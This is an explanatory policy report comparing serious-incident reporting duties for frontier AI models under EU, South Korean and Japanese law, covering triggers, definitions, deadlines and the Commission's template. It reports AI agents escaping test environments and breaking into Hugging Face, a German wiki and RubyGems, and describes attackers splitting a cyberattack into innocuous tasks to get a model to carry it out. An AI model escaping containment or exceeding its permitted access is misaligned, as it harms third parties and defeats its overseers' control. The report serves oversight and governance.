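# Serious incident reporting for frontier AI models in the EU, South Korea and Japan

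## What incident reporting is for, and the three laws compared

Incident reporting means telling an authority, or someone else who can act, that a technology has caused harm or come close to it. Airlines, nuclear plants and drug makers have done this for decades, but it is new for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The European Union, South Korea and Japan each have a law relevant to such reporting, and the three laws differ on who must act first.

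The company that builds a model is usually the first to learn of a problem with it, because its engineers run the tests before release and read the logs afterwards. A government sees neither, so it learns of a problem only if someone reports it, and the public can't be relied on to do so. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll on faulty consumer products, in which 81% of people with a problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency.

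Companies could fill the gap voluntarily, but their written commitments are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the safety policies that developers publish. If a model has a dangerous capability that poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, one company's policy says, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". The graders gave the policy half marks for information sharing and found its wording vague. Outsiders can see even less of the models that a company uses only in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that if developers report only in the documents they issue with each new model, internal uses unconnected to a particular release may go unreported.

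Reporting an AI incident after it happens can help limit further harm, expose weak controls and guide corrections, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026 and found that only six had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

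### Incidents, near misses and early warning signs

Wei and Heim use "incident" for an event that harmed people, property or the environment, or could have. If an AI system writes a cyberweapon and attackers use it, the incident has caused harm. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not, generally because of circumstances outside the system's control. Their example is a political deepfake that a model makes for a user and that social media platforms remove before it spreads.

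An early warning sign is evidence, available before serious harm occurs, that a model can or will do something dangerous. A near miss can be one, and so can a test result, even if nothing has happened outside the test. Suppose a tester asks an unreleased model to break into a replica of a hospital's computer network, and the model succeeds. Wei and Heim would call that capability a hazard. If the company releases the model anyway, the hazard becomes what they call a situation, because the model is now in an environment where it could do harm.

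These stages differ in who can detect them. Harm and near harm leave traces that a victim or a journalist may find. A hazard that has not yet hurt anyone is found only if someone looks for it, through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or another evaluation. Before release, only the developer's staff and outsiders it gives access to can do this.

Inconsistent terms cause confusion when people compare laws. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The OECD, whose definitions they reprint, uses "AI incident" only for events that lead to harm and "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm. The deepfake that nobody saw is an incident under Wei and Heim's definition but a hazard under the OECD's. The EU's legal term, "serious incident", covers only events that lead to certain listed harms.

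### Duties triggered by harm and duties triggered by danger

Any legal duty to report needs a trigger, the fact that starts the reporting period. A harm-triggered duty begins once damage has happened, such as a death or a power grid failure, while a danger-triggered duty begins once the company has evidence that damage could happen. The EU defines a serious incident by harm. The Secure A.I. Act, a bill that US senators proposed in 2024, used danger instead, defining an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as an event that increases the risk of physical or psychological harm.

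In the hospital test example, a company under a harm-triggered duty doesn't have to report anything to the government on the day of the test or the day of release. It has to report only once someone has used the model to attack a real hospital and the damage is serious enough to count. Under a danger-triggered duty that covers test results, the company has to report the test.

A harm-triggered duty can still give the government early warning if a smaller harm comes before a much larger one, or if a cautious company reports more than the law requires. But the government cannot rely on either. Only a danger-triggered duty requires the company to report while the harm is still avoidable, and even that duty works only if the company looks for danger and reports honestly what it finds.

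A drawback of danger triggers is that the company is the first to judge what counts as dangerous. Wei and Heim describe how car makers responded when the US road safety regulator left it unclear which defect-related documents they had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed, answered requests in confusing language and argued that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified. A threshold can also be too low, which overwhelms officials with reports of little use.

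Danger plays a more limited role in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, where it affects only how quickly a developer must report. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The shorter deadline can apply even if nobody has been hurt, but only when an event meets the statute's definition of a critical safety incident.

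### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

The trigger is only part of a reporting system's design. Wei and Heim reviewed the literature and nine American industries with established incident reporting (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare), and derived seven choices that anyone setting up a system has to make.

| Choice | Main options |
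|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning how to prevent future harm, or holding someone accountable for past harm |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims or third parties report; a government body, a company or a private database receives |
| Type of event | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm |
| Compulsion | Voluntary, or mandatory by law |
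| Anonymity | Open; confidential, so that only trusted parties know who reported; or anonymous |
| Follow-up | Sharing with trusted parties, publication, investigation or regulatory action |

A reporting system's goal constrains most of its other design choices. A pilot who expects a fine for admitting an error will keep quiet, so systems meant for learning tend to promise leniency. Accountability requires penalties, and Wei and Heim found that few systems have both goals because of this conflict. They suggest that a government wanting both may need two systems.

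The same tension affects the choice of who receives the reports. Regulators usually run mandatory reporting systems because they can act on what they learn. Bodies without enforcement powers win trust more easily. They also have less reason to avoid bad news, whereas a regulator may fear that many reports will reflect badly on its own work.

Events are usually classified as safety or security events. Safety measures protect people from an AI system, while security measures protect the system from people. Most of the reporting systems that Wei and Heim reviewed do not accept reports of both safety and rights incidents, but the EU AI Act includes both in its definition of a serious incident.

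Anonymity matters most for individual employees, who fear reprisals. When the law requires a company to report, the authority normally knows which company it is, and needs to know in order to ask further questions. AI lags furthest behind older industries in following up on reports. Wei and Heim found no settled methods for investigating reported AI incidents.

### What older industries learned about near misses and compulsion

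Near misses are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. An inspector told only about major harm would have missed more than 99% of those incidents. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Wei and Heim argue that AI near misses are worth collecting if AI incidents follow the same proportions, which nobody has shown.

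Near-miss reporting systems tend to be voluntary. A government could make them compulsory, but safety researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not suffer for it.

Compulsory reporting generally applies to severe harm. American hospitals, airlines and makers of medical devices all have such duties, and these duties produce information. One analysis estimates that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database because the law requires them to. Some evidence suggests that reporting duties also affect behaviour. A 2023 study by Kesari found that laws requiring firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and firms there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this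 loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1%. Complaints are an indirect measure, but the loophole shows that companies follow the exact wording of a definition when deciding what to report.

The best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. The US aviation regulator chose the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run it. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator cannot use them to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. Rail officials copied the model, also with NASA running it, but only 23 of some 800 American railroads joined.

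Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation here. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details, and the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the other aviation schemes. Close cooperation between regulator and industry helped in aviation, but it could also make an AI regulator too friendly to the companies it oversees. These objections are stronger for frontier models because so few companies build them. If two or three stayed out of a voluntary scheme, it would miss much of the field.

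Wei and Heim conclude that mandatory reporting alone may not be enough for learning, and that voluntary channels can supply the near misses and hazards it leaves out. In the industries they studied, mandatory reporting mostly covers harm, and most early warnings are submitted voluntarily. A government that copies only the mandatory rules will therefore hear mainly about damage already done. These findings call for some caution because the cases are American and Wei and Heim did not weigh the overall costs of reporting against its benefits.

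### The three laws

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its *Article 55*, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk (the legal class for the most capable models) to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that came into force six days earlier, postponed the duties on "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, among other changes.

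The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) administers South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the act places extra safety duties on operators of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations). These operators may have to put a risk management plan in place and report the results to MSIT.

Japan's AI Promotion Act does not require companies to report incidents, so the government must act first. Article 16 has the government analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and interests, and Article 7 obliges businesses to cooperate with government measures. The Act was promulgated on 4 June 2025, and its general provisions and basic measures took effect that day. The chapters on a national AI plan and an AI headquarters took effect later, on a date the Cabinet had to set within three months. The Prime Minister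 chairs the headquarters and the Cabinet Office handles its affairs, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025).

Laws built this differently are hard to compare clause by clause. Four questions apply to all of them:

1. Whom does the law cover? The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and Japan's Act has none.
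2. What triggers a report? It could be harm, danger, a date in the calendar or a request from an official.
3. How soon does the government hear? Wei and Heim suggest a short first notice for severe incidents, with the details to follow once the company has investigated.
4. What happens if nobody reports? The answer depends on the penalty for silence, and on whether officials have any other way of finding out.

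## Which events the EU counts as serious incidents

Two provisions of the AI Act decide which events a company has to report. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act creates the duty: providers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, together with "possible corrective measures to address them". Besides the AI Office, national authorities receive reports "as appropriate". Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* quotes in full, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that involves an AI system and "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four harms:

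- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of the way critical infrastructure is managed or operated
- infringement of obligations in EU law that are "intended to protect fundamental rights"
- serious harm to property or the environment

Neither provision mentions danger, test results or near misses, so the duty is triggered by harm alone.

### Which companies have the duty

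Article 55 binds only providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and passing the 10^25 FLOP threshold may not be enough to put a model in that class. The threshold creates a presumption that the model has "high-impact capabilities". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that such capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because a model must also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk. If this is right, a provider could accept that its model is above the threshold and still deny that it has to report serious incidents.

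Some dangerous models may fall outside the class. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a protein model and the risk that releasing such models could make bioweapons easier to develop. It concludes that ESM3 does not seem to qualify under the current rules, partly because the Act is ambiguous and partly because the Commission interprets it narrowly in its guidelines. A serious incident involving a model outside the class would create no duty under Article 55.

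Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have a separate reporting duty under Article 73 and normally report to national market surveillance authorities. Both duties use the definition in Article 3(49). According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), however, the Act explicitly requires the competent authority to respond, for example with a recall, only when the incident involves a high-risk system. With a systemic-risk model, the Commission decides whether to act.

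*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law of July 2026, appears to have left Articles 55(1)(c) and 3(49) unchanged. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which takes the amendment into account, still describes Article 55(1)(c) as a duty to report "without undue delay", with no fixed period. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law-firm summary, adds that the regulation neither suspends nor defers the obligations on general-purpose models. The evidence on Article 3(49) is less direct. Commentators writing in September and November 2026 still measured incidents against the same four harms. The amendment did add Article 75(1a), under which a defined class of providers with Article 73 duties now report directly to the AI Office instead of through member states.

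### What each harm requires

The Commission explains the four harms in most detail in its draft guidance on Article 73. The guidance covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission states that it does not deal with reports under Article 55(1)(c). Both duties use the same definition, so the draft is still good evidence of how officials understand it. But frontier model providers cannot treat the draft as rules, and the Commission could change it before adopting a final version.

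"Incident or malfunctioning" is a broad term. The Commission's examples include misclassifications, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour". If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running code or using websites) left its test environment, that would easily qualify. Whether an incident is serious depends on the harm that follows.

Harm to health is the least contentious category. The draft includes injuries that put someone in hospital, temporary or permanent loss of a bodily function, and psychological illness that stops a person from carrying out significant daily activities. Such an illness caused by a chatbot could therefore count as a serious incident even without a physical injury.

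Disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible, and the second condition excludes many disruptions. Under the draft, a disruption is serious if, for example, it might pose an imminent threat to life or it disrupts social and economic activity. The Commission judges irreversibility by whether physical infrastructure has to be rebuilt, whether soil, air or water is contaminated, and whether essential records are permanently lost. It also considers the permanent loss of a critical node, such as a power substation that would take years to replace.

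Suppose an AI agent breaks into a power company's network and blacks out a city for two days, after which engineers restart the system without replacing any equipment. The disruption is serious but reversible, so it does not count as harm to infrastructure. The provider would have to report the blackout only if it led to another listed harm, such as the death of a patient on a ventilator. Or suppose an agent wipes a hospital's patient records. The disruption is reversible if the hospital has good backups, but if it has none, the loss may be irreversible and the provider may have to report it. The duty to report can therefore depend on the hospital's backups, even though the model did the same thing and is equally dangerous in either case.

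The EU's cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, has a lower threshold. According to the Commission's draft, it requires operators of essential services to notify the authorities of any incident that has caused severe operational disruption or is capable of causing it. A power company might therefore have to notify its national authority of an attack that the AI provider does not have to report to Brussels.

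The fundamental rights category has the opposite problem, because its wording is very broad. The other three harms have to be serious, but this one does not, so on a literal reading even a minor breach of discrimination law would count. The Commission rejects that reading in its draft, which says that only infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale should be reportable. One example is a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action. A court might still follow the literal wording of the Act.

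Frontier models are probably most likely to cause an incident in this category by leaking personal data, since data protection is a Charter right. But Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank CEPA, that most of the reported attacks by runaway AI agents exposed no personal data.

The criterion of harm to property is difficult to apply to computer intrusions. Under the draft, damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The Commission also considers how permanent the damage is and whether it spreads to related operations. These tests suit a burnt-out electrical transformer better than a compromised server. An intruder who copies files and passwords leaves the victim's machines usable for their intended purpose, even if the victim spends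 a great deal on investigating the breach.

### How a model can lead to harm

Article 3(49) refers to an AI system, while Article 55 binds the provider of a model, and the Act distinguishes the two. In the passages that *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reprints, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. A model provider could therefore argue that an incident in another company's product involved only that company's system and fell outside the model provider's duties.

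*Recital 115*, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, weakens this argument. Under this recital, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A recital cannot create a duty by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles. The mismatch also matters less for agents, because a model that can run code and send messages already has the extra components that make it a system.

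The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, matters more because the thief can then run the model without the provider's safeguards. But at that point no AI system has malfunctioned, and none of the four harms has happened.

The link between the incident and the harm can be "direct or indirect". In its draft, the European Commission proposes treating an incident as a cause if the specific harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. This applies even if another person's decision contributed to the harm. For example, if an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result and gives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly harmed the patient. The causal link only has to be likely, but the harm must have happened.

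The draft limits indirect causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so a provider that wanted to avoid reporting would have to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. This would be difficult in the case of a cyberattack if the provider had tested the model's ability to assist one.

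A harder problem is that each organisation may see only part of the chain of events. The provider might have logs of a customer asking for help with network code, while the hospital has logs of an intruder shutting down its systems. Unless someone connects the two, the provider won't know that it has an incident to report.

### The addition of cybersecurity breaches

A computer break-in is not in itself one of the four harms. The Commission and the AI Office have tried to cover break-ins in documents that rank below the Act. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) commits its signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), which summarises the Code's detailed measures, shows cybersecurity breaches as a separate category with its own deadline. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the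 Commission's reporting template also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of model weights, alongside the four statutory harms. Fischer and Presta report that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

This adds the theft of model weights to the reportable events, which Article 3(49) handles badly. It also shifts the trigger for reporting somewhat from harm towards danger, because a company has to report the theft before anyone has used the stolen model to hurt people.

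However, none of these documents can change the Act. The Code is voluntary. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. She reports that X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting commitment, and that Meta has not signed. The template is a means of demonstrating compliance with Article 55(1)(c), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Both Fischer and Presta and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* note that the guidelines are not binding.

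The addition therefore has more force for some companies than for others. Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. If a signatory such as OpenAI didn't report a serious breach, it would break its own commitment and could no longer cite the Code as evidence that it had met its reporting duty. Signatories that follow the Code could still face enforcement, because the AI Office states in it that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

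Meta has made no such commitment. To penalise it for failing to report a breach, the Commission would have to show that the breach met the definition in Article 3(49), and Meta could contest that in court. The guidelines would set out the Commission's interpretation, but they would not bind the court.

The Code also gives near misses a role they do not have in the Act. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training company's website, finds near misses in three of the Code's measures. They can require a signatory to reassess its safety framework, they can be grounds for updating a Model Report (the document describing a model's risks to the AI Office), and signatories draw on them to identify systemic risks. None of these measures requires a separate report for each near miss. But signatories promise to keep their Model Reports up to date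 and to notify the AI Office of them, so some information about near misses could reach officials through these reports.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. OpenAI told the AI Office about it, but it is less certain whether the Act required OpenAI to do so.

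Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether the attack was a serious incident under the Act. They argue that the Act's definition requires one of the listed harms, and that the attack caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. Under the Commission's guidance, cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding. The definition therefore "arguably" did not cover the attack.

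They link that claim to an article on the legal site Lawfare, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). But Bastians and Herbosch write in their subtitle that the break-in "was reportable under the EU AI Act, but future incidents may not be". If both are true, the duty to report this break-in must have depended on something that another incident could lack, which would explain the reference to luck in the title. The article therefore warns about gaps in the Act and doesn't support the view that OpenAI could lawfully have kept quiet.

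The facts that Fischer and Presta list make it look hard to argue that the statute required a report. The break-in would probably have to count as serious damage to property or a breach of data protection law to fit one of the four harms, and the Commission's draft sets a high threshold for both. OpenAI's signature on the Code is a firmer basis for reporting. The Code lists cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI had promised to report a serious one whatever the right reading of Article 3(49). A company that had not signed could have relied on the narrower reading.

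OpenAI also filed a serious incident report with the Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, an event that seems further from the definition. Hennis points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no published account identified a breach of fundamental rights law. The Commission confirmed that it had the report but did not say which provision required it. Hennis suggests that OpenAI had little to gain from a narrow reading, since it had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more. If so, OpenAI's reports reflect one company's caution in the autumn of 2026 and are poor evidence of what the law requires.

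Harm-based rules in the United States have raised similar doubts. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

### Tests before release

The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, which also raises the question of whether the Act applies. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity that takes place before a model or system goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, as quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, similarly leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company whose unreleased model escaped from a test could therefore argue that the Act does not apply to the test, and that the model is not yet legally a general-purpose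 AI model.

In an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express in October 2026, four members of the European Parliament argue that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans "unprotected". One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. He had also told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the AI Office can restrict or recall dangerous models. He was referring to models "placed on the EU market", so the two statements are compatible.

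Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious. He told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He describes the Act as product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market". Such a law is hard to apply to a model that has broken into a real company's computers but has never been on sale.

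The Commission rejects the lawmakers' claim. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that officials can enforce the Act against providers from the testing phase onwards if there is "a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market", according to The New Indian Express. He said this includes cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse. The Commission also told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired.

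Parts of the EU AI Act support the Commission. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. Recital 115 also covers serious incidents caused by a model's development. These references to development would have little effect if every duty began at release.

Regnier's condition that the loss of control must affect the EU's internal market is the weak point in the Commission's answer. Article 3(49) contains no such condition and does not list loss of control as a harm. Even if the Act applies to tests, Article 55(1)(c) requires a provider to report an escape only if it leads to one of the four harms or counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. Regnier's reply concerns when the Commission can enforce the Act, so a company could accept it and still conclude that a particular escape was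 not a serious incident.

The exclusion is also narrower than the phrase "testing phase" suggests, since it concerns activity before a model reaches the market. It gives a company much less protection when it tests a model it already sells. Internal use can also place a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this happens when a provider builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are excepted, but not if the model has systemic risk. A company that gives its engineers an unreleased frontier model as a working tool may therefore already have duties under the Act, while one that runs the model only in a laboratory evaluation has a stronger claim to the exclusion.

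The Commission appears to apply its broader reading. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a May 2026 incident in which the company's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and where the EU was affected. The answers could help the Commission show that an escape met Regnier's condition.

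### Incidents among many agents

The definition refers to "an AI system" in the singular, and critics say this wording poorly fits incidents among several agents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the draft guidance on Article 73. Much of the criticism also applies to Article 55, because the definition is the same.

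Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the Commission assumes a single system behind each incident. Their example is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without anyone coordinating them. They also object to the focus on single events. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-linked group had used its model Claude in a large cyberattack. The attackers had concealed their purpose by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless, which Claude carried out. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that such an attack would not clearly be reportable under the draft, since the damage came from the tasks in combination.

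The Commission's causal test works poorly in cases like these. Suppose ten companies each have ten agents flooding an emergency call centre, and any fifty agents would be enough to block it. Without any one company's agents, the other ninety would still have blocked it. Each company can therefore say that the harm would have occurred without its agents, so none of them counts as a cause under the test, even though someone may have died because the call centre was blocked. The draft's wording leaves some room for a different result, because it refers to the harm "in its concrete form", and ninety agents might have blocked the call centre for a shorter time than a hundred. But companies would have to settle that question before they knew whether to report.

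The German case would probably fall outside the four harms even if one algorithm had caused the whole increase in fuel prices, because higher prices do not kill anyone or damage property. When all the agents run on one company's models, as in the Hugging Face break-in, the provider is easy to identify. Causation is hardest to establish when agents from different companies interact, because each provider sees only its own logs.

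The OECD's definition, which the European Commission reprints in the draft, avoids part of this problem by covering an "event, circumstance or series of events" involving "one or more AI systems". It also includes harm to communities, which Article 3(49) omits. The Commission says in the draft that it wants to align with the OECD where possible, but guidance cannot add to the Act's wording.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a debate over whether mandatory reporting should cover only serious incidents, as it does in the EU, or every incident and near miss. Supporters of the wider duty argue that it could catch harms that look insignificant one at a time but gradually become severe in aggregate. Like any low threshold, this would increase the workload, especially if officials have to read each report themselves. Fernández Ashman and colleagues propose adding confidential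 channels through which users, researchers and whistleblowers could report what they see. Someone outside the companies may be the first to notice that several providers' agents are contributing to the same harm.

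## How a provider reports to the EU AI Office, and by when

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it sets no deadline in days and doesn't list what a report must include. Signatories of the Code of Practice have agreed to deadlines in days and to a list of required contents. Commitment 9 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers the procedure from searching for incidents to storing the files.

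### How a provider has to look for incidents

In the Code, the AI Office asks signatories to consider different ways of monitoring for incidents. Examples include collecting user feedback, paying outsiders who find flaws, logging the model's inputs and outputs, and checking software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model. Signatories may choose among these methods.

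Signatories must also review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must make it easy for users, companies that build on the model and other third parties to report incidents to the signatory or the authorities.

This work has to start before an incident, while the evidence still exists. A company that deletes an AI agent's logs after two weeks can't reconstruct an attack that the victim discovers two months later. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that AI Office staff raised monitoring at a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026 and explained how data on real-world use can help providers assess risks.

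Hennis argues that monitoring public forums, an optional method, is what would have revealed the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, but OpenAI's choice of methods is not public. Many of the listed methods work only once people outside the company are using the model. During testing, the company depends mainly on its own logs, even though Commitment 9 covers a model's entire life.

### What the report contains

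Signatories promise to report nine kinds of information, to the best of their knowledge. Seven of them belong in the initial report:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's involvement
- what the company has done or intends to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

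The company can supply the other two items later. One is a root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The other is any pattern from the company's monitoring that seems connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

A company that hasn't finished its investigation still files its report and notes what information is missing. The recommendation to the authorities may be the most useful item in an early report, because officials can act on it while the facts are still incomplete. After a theft of model weights, for example, a provider could suggest that officials warn hospitals and power companies to expect attacks.

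### The deadlines

The deadline for the initial report depends on the kind of incident the model directly or indirectly led to. The deadlines below come from Measure 9.3 of the AI Office's Code.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
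| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. Suppose a newspaper reports a cyberattack on 3 May, and on 20 May a provider finds in its logs that the attackers used its model. The five days run from 20 May. How well the deadlines work therefore depends on how well providers monitor for incidents, because the period may never start for a provider that never checks.

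The duty to report applies once the provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, even if it has no proof. The provider's own staff are the first to judge when a suspicion has become reasonable, and an outsider would find it hard to show afterwards that they should have reached that judgment a week earlier.

The Code sets these deadlines in "days" but uses "business days" elsewhere, so weekends presumably count. Signatories may miss a deadline only "in exceptional circumstances", a phrase the Code does not define.

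The deadline depends on the type of harm, not its scale. A provider has ten days to report a death, whether one person died or a hundred. If an incident falls into several categories, the shortest deadline applies to the first report. The five-day deadline for breaches is the most useful for early warning, because a theft or an intrusion can happen before any of the harms listed in the Act.

After the initial report, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the same intervals. The provider must keep its records for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the provider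 may cover them in one set of reports, as long as it meets the deadlines for the earliest incident.

### An example: stolen model weights

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a released model on 20 February 2027, and the provider's security team discovers the theft on 1 March. The model's involvement is obvious, so the reporting deadlines run from that day. The provider files each report on the last permitted day and completes its corrective measures on 15 May.

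| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 6 March 2027 | Initial report, five days after the discovery |
| 3 April 2027 | First update, four weeks after the initial report |
| 1 May 2027 | Second update, four weeks later |
| 14 July 2027 | Final report, 60 days after the provider resolved the incident |
| 14 July 2032 | End of the five-year period for keeping the final report |

The date of the theft does not affect the deadlines. If the provider had discovered it in June, the initial report would have been due in June. A provider that files its initial report early must also send its first update earlier. If it filed on 3 March, the update would be due on 31 March.

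In this example, the thief still has the weights on 15 May, and the provider can probably never get them back. The provider can still close the case, because the Code's glossary treats an incident as resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The regular updates then stop, even though the danger to the public may last for years.

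If the provider learns on 20 April that the thief used the model in a cyberattack on a hospital and that a patient died, it has another incident to report. The report is due by 25 April because of the cyberattack. For the death alone, it would be due by 30 April.

### The Commission's template

The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert notes that the template's fields follow the information required under Commitment 9, and act legal lists the same nine items. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission issued it in PDF and Word and said it would make reporting more consistent. act legal would have expected a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, since each has its own deadline.

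The Commission also states, as does a recital in the Code, that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis thinks this makes it easier to report a doubtful case, which a provider would otherwise be tempted to argue fell below the legal threshold. act legal compares the principle to EU data protection law, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but it is not sure the principle will hold in practice.

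The statement is much weaker than the protection American pilots have when they report to NASA. The AI Office does not promise in the Code to refrain from investigating a company that reports, or from using the report against it. A root cause analysis that describes a failed safeguard could lead officials to ask whether the provider had managed its risks properly. Companies therefore have some reason to report cautiously, but Commission spokesman Regnier said that reports are "not just a tick-box" and that providers must be precise about the measures they propose.

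### Who sees a report

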